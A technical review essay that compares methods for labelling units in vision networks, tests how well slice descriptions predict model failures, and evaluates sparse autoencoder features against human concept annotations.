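The team's main results use the SigLIP prior. With this prior, all three list-based methods do better on average than both methods that generate text, and Linear Explanations comes first by a wide margin.

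But the SigLIP prior may favour Linear Explanations, which chose its labels by how well SigLIP's estimates matched the activations. If SigLIP wrongly detects a concept in pictures that happen to activate the unit, the error makes the method more likely to choose that label and also raises the label's score. With the flat prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect narrows to 0.016 and isn't statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT-B/16). Linear Explanations remains significantly ahead of the other three methods, and Describe-and-Dissect moves slightly ahead of INVERT. The team got similar results with SigLIP 2 as the prior, but SigLIP 2 is too closely related to SigLIP to rule out a shared bias.

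However, the flat prior makes the scores less accurate. In the trial on known concepts, with the number of ratings used in the study, the expected error in a label's correlation was about 25% with the flat prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior. SigLIP's estimates without human votes had an error about 15% higher than the combined method's, so they were roughly as accurate as human votes alone. But the labels in this trial were ImageNet categories, which SigLIP probably recognises more reliably than long generated phrases.

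Another test does not use SigLIP as a judge. For each class in a different dataset, the team took the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest in meaning to the class name and measured how well the unit detected that class. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the units found through Linear Explanations had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-100 and on Places365, a collection of scenes, but Linear Explanations came first on both. Class names are short nouns, so this test probably favors labels from a word list. But the test comes from the paper that introduced Describe-and-Dissect, so it was not designed to put that method at a disadvantage.

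The team is also less partial than it might seem, because Oikarinen and Weng, who developed CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, co-wrote the Describe-and-Dissect paper with Kulkarni, another team member.

The ranking below the top two is less certain. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the study, used only 90 pictures and two raters, for $720 in total. Averaged over both priors, the correlations fell between the draft and the final version from 0.195 to 0.163 for Linear Explanations, 0.160 to 0.122 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.125 to 0.092 for MAIA, 0.122 to 0.106 for INVERT and 0.120 to 0.095 for Describe-and-Dissect. MAIA dropped from third place to last.

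### All the labels predict poorly

The best average correlation in the study, 0.213, means that the label accounts for about 4.5% of the variation in a unit's activation. With the flat prior, the best correlation is 0.114, which accounts for 1.3%. The best and worst methods are much closer to each other than either is to predicting a unit's activation well.

Noisy ratings explain part of this. Agreement among the raters was 0.27 for ResNet-50's labels and 0.19 for ViT-B/16's, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among three members of the team was 0.77 when they rated pictures for the trial units. Some labels were also impossible to rate, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which MAIA sometimes returned.

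However, the automated screening involved no human raters. Linear Explanations also averaged only 0.241 on ResNet-50 and 0.297 on ViT-B/16 with one label per unit. Many of the units seem hard to describe. One ResNet-50 unit responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single natural phrase would predict it well. The team found no very high scores among the ResNet-50 examples it examined, but ViT-B/16 had several units with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats.

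### Why generated labels did not do better

Methods based on large language models did not beat simpler ones, which Oikarinen and colleagues found somewhat surprising. They suggest two reasons. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect both start from a unit's exemplars, so their labels can be too specific to predict weaker activations. Language models also produce labels of uneven quality. For one ResNet-50 unit, MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" was the best label, but other labels were too narrow or missed the concept.

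The focus on exemplars can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP-Dissect also uses only the 100 pictures that activate a unit most, and it came second. It may have an advantage because it has to choose a single common word, such as "dog", which leaves little room to be too specific. A describer given 15 pictures of dogs on sofas can add the sofa. INVERT compares pictures across the whole range of activations, but this doesn't help much because it scores labels by AUC, which ignores most of the pictures that a label misses when the concept is rare and so hardly penalises labels that are too narrow.

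The results give little direct support for the idea that MAIA's average is lower because its labels are uneven in quality. If its labels were much more erratic than CLIP-Dissect's, its correlations should vary more from unit to unit. But with the SigLIP prior, the two methods' averages have the same standard error, 0.008 on ResNet-50 and 0.017 on ViT-B/16. Both averages come from 100 units, so the scores varied by about the same amount. This doesn't rule out uneven quality, since some of the variation arises because some units are easier to describe than others. Still, MAIA's lower average seems to reflect labels that are somewhat worse in general, not just a few very bad ones.

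These results also help explain why Describe-and-Dissect did well in its developers' own study, where raters preferred its labels for about half the units. Those raters saw only exemplars, and a label may describe what the exemplars have in common but still poorly predict the unit's activations on the other 49,900 or so pictures.

The comparison covers only late layers of two ImageNet classifiers, so it doesn't test whether free text helps in the middle layers, where Bai and colleagues think single words fail most. The raters weren't experts, which the team says might favour simple labels over ones that require specialist knowledge. The team also expects language-model methods to do better on sparse autoencoder features, because exemplars represent those features more fully.

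The team also replaced the models that write the descriptions, using Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Describe-and-Dissect and GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V in MAIA. It argues that neither change made the labels worse, since Describe-and-Dissect's developers had found an older Llama model to be better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4V. Both replacements date from 2024, so the results don't show how a current language model would do. A better model's labels would also have to justify the time needed to generate them. Describing all 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last block took about 5 minutes with CLIP-Dissect, an hour with Linear Explanations, 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours with MAIA.

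### LINE's results favour generated text

Zaigrajew and colleagues report nearly the opposite. They compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on 100 units from each of six networks. On the CoSy benchmark, LINE came first on every network, with an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect.

The test closely resembles LINE's own search, because both normally use Stable Diffusion XL to generate images from a phrase and then measure how strongly those images activate the unit. A phrase could therefore do well in both because of how this generator happens to draw it, and a label would lose little or nothing for being too narrow. The AUC shows that LINE is good at finding phrases whose generated images activate units, but it is weak evidence that the labels predict how the units respond to other images.

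The correlations are more informative. Zaigrajew and colleagues used SigLIP to measure how similar each image was to a unit's label and correlated this with the unit's activations. They print the correlations in units of one tenth, so the 0.81 in their results for ResNet-50 means 0.081. On the usual scale, the figures are:

| Network | Trained on | LINE | Describe-and-Dissect | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect |
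|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

LINE has the highest overall average, at 0.047, against 0.042 for Describe-and-Dissect, 0.030 for INVERT and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. Its lead over Describe-and-Dissect depends on the last two networks, both transformers, where Zaigrajew and colleagues note that a bug in Describe-and-Dissect's original code affected its results. On the four convolutional networks, the two methods are effectively tied, with Describe-and-Dissect averaging 0.058 and LINE 0.056. The bug may also have lowered Describe-and-Dissect's average AUC, which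 is 0.83 without the transformers, but LINE's is still 0.95 on those four networks.

The values are even lower than in the crowdsourced study. LINE's overall average of 0.047 corresponds to about 0.2% of the variation in activation. LINE still beats CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which use listed labels, on all six networks.

LINE's results are hard to reconcile with those of *Beyond Top Activations*, which also used SigLIP in its automated screening and examined the same pooled layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. *Beyond Top Activations* reports correlations of 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.153 for Describe-and-Dissect. In LINE's evaluation, the scores are lower and the ranking is reversed, with 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.066 for Describe-and-Dissect.

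The way the two teams used SigLIP may explain part of this. Oikarinen's team used the probability that a picture shows the concept, which is close to zero for most pictures when the concept is rare. Zaigrajew's team used the similarity between picture and label. Similarity also varies among pictures that don't show the concept, such as a car and a lamp when the label is "dog", which would lower the correlation. Using similarity could also change the order, because a vague or descriptive phrase might be somewhat similar to many related pictures without being true of them. Differences in the word lists, the describers or the exact versions of the networks may also contribute.

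Zaigrajew and colleagues did not include Linear Explanations, which makes the disagreement harder to resolve. We can't estimate whether LINE would outperform it by combining their results with the crowdsourced ones, because the two sets of results conflict even for the methods both studies tested. Zaigrajew and colleagues also did not use human ratings for the correlations.

### Separating vocabulary from objective

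Linear Explanations and LINE differ in both where their labels come from and what they optimise. Linear Explanations selects labels that fit activations over the whole range, and it does best when tested on correlation over that range. LINE selects phrases whose generated pictures activate the unit, and it does best when tested on how strongly such pictures activate it. Comparing the two methods would therefore confuse the effect of the vocabulary with that of the objective. Some automated results in *Beyond Top Activations* come closer to separating these effects.

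One version of Linear Explanations uses ImageNet's own labels, which are nearly the same vocabulary as INVERT's, so most of the difference between the two methods should come from how they select a label. With one label per unit, this version scored 0.270 on ViT-B/16, about twice INVERT's 0.134, but on ResNet-50 it scored 0.179 to INVERT's 0.187. The selection objective can therefore matter a lot on one network and very little on another.

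Naming more concepts in a description also improves prediction. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 0.241 with one concept and 0.377 with an average of 4.7, a gain more than twice the gap between CLIP-Dissect and the one-concept version. If a unit responds to both trains and invertebrates, for example, naming both helps more than finding a better word for either. On ViT-B/16, the score rose only from 0.297 to 0.349, with an average of 1.8 concepts, perhaps because more of its units respond to a single thing.

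A better objective or more concepts won't help if the list lacks the right words. Clustered Compositional Explanations, which extends Network Dissection, divides a unit's activations into five ranges and describes each separately, so it covers weak activations as well as strong ones. With up to 15 labels per unit, it scored only 0.151 on ResNet-50, less than CLIP-Dissect did with a single word. Its labels come from Broden, which according to Oikarinen and colleagues probably lacks the animal species needed to describe late units in ImageNet classifiers.

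LINE's results on scene classifiers may show a similar effect. Describe-and-Dissect's correlation was more than three times INVERT's on the two networks trained on Places365, but the two methods differed much less on the ResNets trained on ImageNet. INVERT usually takes its labels from ImageNet, which has many animals but few rooms or landscapes, so generated text would have a larger advantage on scene classifiers. Giving INVERT a list of scenes might remove that advantage, as the 1,000 class names did for CLIP-Dissect on ImageNet's output units.

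Vocabulary therefore explains large differences when a list comes from the wrong subject area. When the list covers the area reasonably well, the objective and the number of concepts seem to matter more. On ResNet-50, for example, using a longer list than ImageNet's class names improved Linear Explanations only slightly. It remains unknown how well generated phrases would do if a method selected them to fit the whole range of activations.

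An experiment could answer this by combining two sources of labels with two objectives. For each unit, researchers would prepare two equally large pools of candidate labels, one from a word list and one of generated phrases. The describer would need to see images from the whole range of activations, or it might never propose a phrase that fits the weaker ones. From each pool, the researchers would choose the label that best fits the exemplars and the label that best correlates with activations on half of the images. Human raters would judge these four labels on the other half, without a SigLIP prior.

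Comparing the two labels from the same pool would measure the effect of the objective, and comparing labels from different pools under the same objective would measure the effect of vocabulary. At $2.16 per label, rating four labels for each of 100 units would cost $864 per network, though more votes would be needed to make up for the missing prior. Running the experiment on both ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, with the same word list, would also show whether generated phrases help only where the list has gaps. If generated phrases also did better than listed ones on ImageNet under the correlation objective, that would be strong evidence for writing labels instead of choosing them from a list.

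## Does a description that fits a slice show where the model fails?

Descriptions of failures also have to hold on new images, and people may act on them directly. Suppose a company tests a self-driving car's detector on photographs from dashboard cameras. A slice-finding tool returns a group of photographs in which the detector missed a stop sign, and an engineer notices that nearly all of them show snow. She reports that the detector fails on stop signs in snow. The company can then collect more photographs in snowy regions and retrain the detector, or delay the car's launch there.

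Nari Johnson and colleagues use this example in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* to show the harm a wrong description can do. If the detector does as well in snow as elsewhere, the company works on the wrong pictures and the real weakness remains. Retraining on snow could also make the detector worse on other groups of pictures.

### Fitting the slice without predicting the errors

Johnson and colleagues judge a description by all the images that match it, whether or not they are in the slice. Let $D$ be all the images of an object, such as stop signs, and $\Phi$ the ones that match the description. The performance gap of model $f$ is

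$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x)=y\big)-\frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\Phi}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

The first term is the model's accuracy on all images of the object, and the second is its accuracy on the images that match the description. A description counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$, set at 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

In an invented example, a company has 10,000 photographs of stop signs:

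| Group | Photographs | Missed signs | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stop signs | 10,000 | 2,000 | 80% | – |
| In snow | 1,000 | 200 | 80% | 0 |
| Sign partly covered by snow | 100 | 60 | 40% | 40 points |

A description can fit a slice of failures without showing where the model fails. For example, a tool might return 20 signs that a detector missed, 18 of them in snow. "In snow" fits 90% of the slice, but the detector finds 80% of all signs in snow, the same as its usual rate. The 18 photographs come from the 200 snowy ones the detector missed, and the tool didn't show the engineer the 800 it got right. If the signs in all 18 are partly covered by snow, "partly covered by snow" fits the slice equally well and is correct, but the engineer can't tell from the slice alone which description is better.

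Because slice-finding tools look for errors, a description can easily fit the slice they return even when the model is usually right on images that match the description. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A tool that returns only the other 10% could lead a user to think that the classifier always fails on such images.

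### What people wrote about 60 slices

To find out how often slices mislead people, Johnson and colleagues trained a network to detect objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 91 kinds of object. They planted no errors. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, 40 in total. PlaneSpot works much like Domino, but it uses the network's own representation of each image, compressed to two dimensions, instead of CLIP vectors, together with the network's confidence. As a baseline, they made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors.

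The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 of the 60 groups without knowing where they came from, so three people described each group and the study collected 180 descriptions. For each group, a participant looked at 20 images, with the errors marked in red, described a single concept that covered as many of the images as possible, and then selected the images that fitted it.

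To check a description, the team used CLIP to rank the photographs of the object by similarity to the text. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched the description. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to the object's name. They left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs. Both samples came from the same test set as the slices, so some of a slice's own errors may have counted in favour of its description.

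By this check, 51% of the remaining 136 descriptions were correct. The team repeated it with two variations, and the share changed considerably:

| Source of the group | Images that fitted, out of 20 | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with the whole class | Correct, contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

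The first variation compares the matching photographs with all photographs of the object instead of CLIP's top 100. CLIP seems to favour clear, typical views, which are easier for the network. The network detected broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The matching photographs also come from a CLIP search, so they may overstate how well the network does on all photographs that fit the description. The second variation also uses all photographs of the object for comparison, but it ranks photographs by how much better they fit the description than the object's name. This search found more matching photographs but also harder ones.

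The share of correct descriptions is therefore uncertain, but the methods rank in the same order in every version of the check. Domino's lead over random errors is statistically significant each time, while PlaneSpot's is not. Domino's slices do seem to help people find real weaknesses, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on them were wrong by the main check, and nearly half by the strictest one.

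### Coherence did not predict correctness

Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation between how many of a slice's images fitted a description and whether the description was correct. Earlier researchers had often assumed that if most images in a slice shared a description, the model failed on everything the description covered. For descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the number of fitting images had a correlation of 0.06 with correctness and 0.08 with the size of the gap, neither significantly different from zero. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of these slices.

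With fewer than 90 descriptions, the study is too small to rule out a weak relation, and the true correlation could be 0.2 or slightly more. The check is also noisy. If the network is right on 60% of 40 matching photographs and 80% of the comparison sample, the gap of 20 points has a margin of error of about 17 points. With 15 matching photographs, the margin is about 26. Some descriptions probably ended up on the wrong side of the threshold by chance, which would hide part of any relation. Still, if coherence were a good guide to correctness, the most coherent slices should have done visibly better than average.

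People also often described the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices (they agreed, for example, that one showed broccoli on pizza), and all three differed for 30%. Some disagreements may be small, since "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" count as different groups. But the team treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators did, so the standard for agreement wasn't especially strict.

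Small differences in wording can matter, as with signs "in snow" and signs "partly covered by snow". A tool that prints only one sentence for each slice doesn't show the user the alternatives. Asking several people, or running a language model several times, would at least show which descriptions are worth testing.

### Planting blind spots to see which ones tools find

A description can also go wrong because the slice mixes unrelated failures or covers only part of one. Plumb and colleagues, who include everyone who wrote the user study, studied this with SpotCheck, a test in which they know every weakness of the model. They generate simple pictures of shapes that vary in features such as size, colour and texture, and train a network to say whether a picture contains a square. A blind spot is a combination of features, such as a square together with a circle. They give every training picture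 with this combination the wrong label, so the network learns to fail on such pictures.

The team trained 100 such networks, each with one to three blind spots, and ran four slice-finding methods on them. They counted a blind spot as found if the method returned slices that each had at least 80% of their images in the blind spot and together contained at least 80% of the blind spot's images. The second requirement penalises slices that are too narrow, such as "zebras with people" when the network fails on all zebras. They also planted blind spots in networks trained on COCO, where they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

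| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | Blind spots found, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

Every method found fewer blind spots in photographs than in drawings of shapes, despite the lower thresholds. Several other factors made them harder to find:

- **Number:** The methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had more of them. Many misses happened because a method merged several blind spots into one slice, which no single correct description could fit.
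- **Specificity:** Blind spots defined by more features, and therefore rarer, were harder for every method except Spotlight on the shapes, and for all four on COCO.
- **Kind of feature:** All four methods had more trouble with blind spots that depended on where the square was in the picture. Domino and Barlow, which represent images with a separate model, were more sensitive to the kind of feature than the two methods that use the network's own representation.
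- **Settings:** Two settings of Spotlight did about equally well on average but differed in whether they found broad or specific blind spots. A user with a real model has no known blind spots to use for choosing between them.

The results for number and specificity are a reason for caution about the stop-sign detector, because a real detector probably has many weaknesses and some of the dangerous ones may be rare.

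SpotCheck can't show how often slices mislead in the way that "in snow" does. Its networks are right on 99% of the pictures outside the blind spots and wrong on nearly all those inside, so almost every error falls in a real blind spot. The snow problem arises when a model makes occasional errors on a group it usually handles well. This may help explain why PlaneSpot found more of the planted blind spots, while people wrote more correct descriptions from Domino's slices, but the difference between the two methods in the user study's main check was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

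### What changed when people could test their descriptions

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool that lets people test a description while they are still writing it. A user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching pictures in a collection of five billion. The model under study processes them, and the user marks some of the results as correct, wrong or off-topic. AdaVision then looks for pictures that resemble both the description and the failures so far. The user can reword the description after each round, and a language model, GPT-3, suggests new descriptions.

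In a 40-person study, participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that only searched for the text they typed. After seeing how Google's commercial object detector handled new pictures, some narrowed their description of its failures and found that it misses stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with automatic descriptions of Domino's slices. They used six ImageNet classes, including bananas, brooms and lemons, and five descriptions per class from each method. One version of Domino used BERT to fill in sentence templates, and the other used an image-captioning model called OFA to write the descriptions. About 62% of the BERT descriptions and 33% of the OFA ones either were nonsensical, such as "a photo of setup by banana", or did not mention the class, such as "three oranges and an apple on a white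 background" for lemons.

For the remaining descriptions, the team collected 50 new matching pictures each and measured how often two classifiers failed on them:

| Source of the description | Failures, ViT-H/14 | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" and the class name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with BERT | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with OFA | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

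The description "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is clear, but ViT-H/14, the stronger classifier, failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it. The description may fit the photographs in the slice without mentioning what caused the errors.

When used to find new pictures, Domino's coherent descriptions led to about six times as many ViT-H/14 failures as the class name alone. They therefore pointed towards harder pictures, though most of these were still easy for the classifier. Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's failure rates are close to the baselines. This is true of ImageNet's validation set, where ViT-H/14 failed on 11.5% of the pictures, but those pictures come from a different source and failure was defined more loosely there.

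The comparison also gave AdaVision two advantages over Domino. AdaVision's users had searched the same collection that supplied the test pictures, although the test excluded pictures the users had already seen. Domino could use only ImageNet's validation images, which contain few errors by such a strong classifier. The benefit of human steering is more convincing, however, because AdaVision's descriptions predicted errors almost as well on pictures from another source. Before any retraining, ViT-H/14 failed on 27% of matching pictures from the original collection and 23% of those from a Google image search.

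Retraining the classifier on 600 of AdaVision's pictures reduced the failure rate on the Google pictures to 9%, compared with 17% after retraining on the same number of ordinary pictures of these classes. Overall accuracy on ImageNet did not change. A correct description can therefore help people repair a model, although part of the improvement came from having more pictures of these classes.

### Would newer describers solve the problem?

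These studies used slice-finding methods and describers from 2022 or earlier. A current language model is unlikely to write "a photo of setup by banana", so the share of nonsensical descriptions should be much lower today. But in the user study, people wrote the descriptions, and about four in ten of those for Domino and PlaneSpot slices were wrong. Even a better writer who sees only 20 errors can't tell how the vision model does on the pictures the tool left out.

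Later papers mostly cite this result or add their own check instead of repeating the study. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) proposes looking for all examples that match a description, so that users can test a hypothesis on all of them. Gannamaneni and colleagues measured error rates on whole slices and found that one of Domino's top slices of CelebA portraits had slightly fewer errors than the data overall. Another Domino slice coherently showed athletes, but its error rate was much lower than in the slices their own method found.

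Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, tried to make such tests interactive. Their tool groups an object detector's errors, and language models explain each group in free text. Users can then type in their own hypotheses. One driver-assistance expert tested "Car in the snow weather". In the resulting slice, the detector raised five false alarms, missed eight cars and had a recall of 27%, which implies that it found three cars. Its recall over all the test images was 78%.

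This is weaker evidence that snow is a problem than it looks, because the tool searches only the explanations it generated for errors. It adds a correct detection only if that detection's vector is very close to the vector of one of those errors. The results may therefore leave out clearly visible cars in snow that the detector found easily, just as the tool left out 800 signs in the stop-sign example. The expert concluded only that cars covered by snow or branches, or in poor visibility, could be a problem, which is narrower than the query.

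The same tool can also generate text that gets the cause of a failure wrong. For one slice, it explained that a dog detector had mistaken towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Yan, Xuan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had found only part of each dog or that something covered the rest. Most explanations of the individual errors correctly described a partly detected dog and mentioned the towels and pillows nearby. The language model seems to have wrongly connected the two when it summarised these explanations.

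*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids a separate describer because it may misrepresent what the model does. The method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts, such as "dark skin", and use only these predictions to choose a label. It changes one concept prediction at a time to find which affect the label most, groups the errors by these concepts, and names each group after the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

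This connects the name to the model's own calculation, but the method groups only images that the model got wrong, so a concept can distinguish one group of errors from another even if the model usually succeeds when the concept is present. Konforti and colleagues recommend looking first at groups whose images lie close together and have similar wrong labels. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also looks for compact groups of errors. Compactness differs from the number of images that fit a description, so the user study doesn't refute these choices. However, they still need evidence that compact groups lead to correct descriptions.

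GH-ESD comes closer to the necessary test by checking whether errors increase as objects match a description better. Zhang and colleagues used this check to reject the plausible guess "very distant cars".

### A check for any slice description

A description should have to predict errors on images chosen without regard to whether the model got them right. It has to be clear enough for two people to agree on which images match. "Stop signs far from the camera", for example, needs a distance. Testers should then collect matching images that neither the slice-finding tool nor the describer has used, and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on other images of the same object, collected in the same way. They should decide in advance how much lower the accuracy on the matching images must be for the description to pass.

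The sample also has to be large enough to detect the gap. If the model is right on 60% of 100 matching images, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a true gap of 20 points should be visible against a large comparison sample. A random sample is better than the top results of a CLIP search, because the search method can change the answer considerably, as the user study showed.

Testing slightly different descriptions can then show which part of the wording matters. For the stop-sign detector, the company could compare photographs of uncovered signs in snowy streets with photographs of signs partly covered by snow. It could also try signs partly covered by leaves. If the detector misses leaf-covered signs as often as snow-covered ones, the company should collect photographs of partly covered signs in all seasons.

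## Can words express what a vision network responds to?

Testing can show that a description is wrong, but a right one may not exist. A unit may respond to several unrelated things that no single phrase covers. It may respond to one thing that the describer overlooks or that an image generator can't produce. Or it may respond to a pattern that people have no words for. A better language model would help with only some of these problems.

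### Units that respond to several things

Oikarinen's team found a unit in ResNet-50 that responds to both trains and invertebrates. A common explanation for such polysemantic units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent three things:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
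|---|---|---|
| Train | 1 | 1 |
| Invertebrate | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to trains and invertebrates, and neuron 2 to trains and snow, so a label that names one thing would be wrong for either. But the two activations together, $n_1$ and $n_2$, identify each thing: $\max(0,\,n_1+n_2-1)$ is 1 only for the train, $\max(0,\,n_1-n_2)$ only for the invertebrate, and $\max(0,\,n_2-n_1)$ only for the snow. This works as long as the three rarely appear together, since a crab on snow would activate both neurons and be mistaken for a train.

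A sparse autoencoder searches for such combinations automatically. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\sigma\big(W(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b$$

Here $x$ holds the activations of a layer's neurons for one picture, and $z$ holds the activations of the new features, which usually outnumber the neurons. The function $\sigma$ sets negative or weak values to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat x$ stays close to $x$ while few features are active at once. Training does not explicitly favour features that match something people would recognise, so researchers have to test for that separately.

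A simpler remedy is to include several concepts in one description. When Zaigrajew and colleagues joined LINE's three best concepts for each unit with "and", the average correlation with the activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 rose from 0.057 to 0.097. They kept single labels as the default because joined labels can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

### Comparing autoencoder features with human labels

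Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether autoencoder features match concepts that people had already labelled. They used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as wing colour, and everyday photographs from COCO labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features each, on image vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, a vision network trained without text.

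One concept may be split across several features, so the team looked for up to three features that together match each attribute. The procedure picks the best-fitting feature, sets aside the pictures it accounts for, and picks the next feature for the rest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show birds with striped wings. One feature is active on 40 of these and on no other photographs. Another is active on 45 of the remaining 60, and on five photographs of birds without striped wings. The features have F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.60 separately and 0.89 together.

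Klotz and colleagues' procedure counts a picture as a match if either of two features is active. This works when each feature represents a different kind of the same concept, but not when the concept requires both features at once. They give the example of a striped belly, which a network might represent with one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A bird with striped wings and a plain belly would wrongly count as a match.

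A feature can also match an attribute because the two tend to occur together. To check for this, the team used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In the bird pairs, an attribute changes, such as a breast pattern from solid to spotted. In the COCO pairs, an object disappears. The score is

$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{added}}-\Delta_{\text{removed}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change, between −1 and 1, in whether any of the matched features is active. If the features for "spotted breast" switch on in 40% of the pairs and those for "solid breast" switch off in 30%, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7, out of a possible 2. For COCO, where the edits only remove things, the maximum is 1.

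The edits needed a lot of checking, as they did in LINE's object-removal test. People rejected 36% of the COCO pairs that had passed an automatic check, and the final set contains 2,534 pairs approved by a person. Of the 3,063 bird pairs, the team kept 2,933 but inspected only those the automatic check had flagged. A later sample suggests that about a tenth of the unflagged pairs are faulty.

Trained autoencoders did clearly better on both tests than an autoencoder with random weights, which scored close to zero on the edited pairs. Some of the trained autoencoders' features therefore correspond to concepts people use. An earlier measure, the monosemanticity score, rates a feature by how similar the pictures that activate it are to one another. Trained and untrained autoencoders scored almost the same on it. The vision network itself was trained in every case, so these results don't show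 whether features of an untrained network would have matched the labels equally well.

More features did not always help. For one type of autoencoder, the match with the bird attributes improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger autoencoders seem to have found features that accompany an attribute without responding to it. Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

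All four types also matched the bird attributes much less well than a simple classifier trained on the same image vectors to detect each attribute. The vectors therefore contain information about these attributes that the autoencoders did not isolate in a few features. In such cases a suitable direction exists and has a name, so the problem is not the describer or the language. But the classifier found that direction only because people had supplied the labels.

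The test has the usual limitation of a concept list. A feature for something the annotators did not record counts as unmatched, even if that thing is easy to name. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched features capture backgrounds or low-level properties, but they did not test this.

### Predicting autoencoder features from text

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well generated descriptions predict the features' activations, using a score they adapted from research on language models. They divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches, and a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, described each patch. One of Google's Gemma language models read the captions of five strongly activating pictures, along with each patch's activation, and proposed a concept. It then read the captions of five other strongly activating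 pictures and five random ones, and used the concept to predict each patch's activation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The team tested three types of autoencoder on three vision networks and three sets of photographs, 27 combinations in all:

| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Variation reconstructed | Average description score | Monosemanticity score |
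|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

Every autoencoder reconstructed at least 89% of the variation in the network's activations, but none had an average description score above 0.43. Even that may be too high, because the score is a correlation measured on half strongly activating pictures and half random ones. Correlation failed Oikarinen and colleagues' sanity tests on such samples, where it often fails to detect that a description is too broad.

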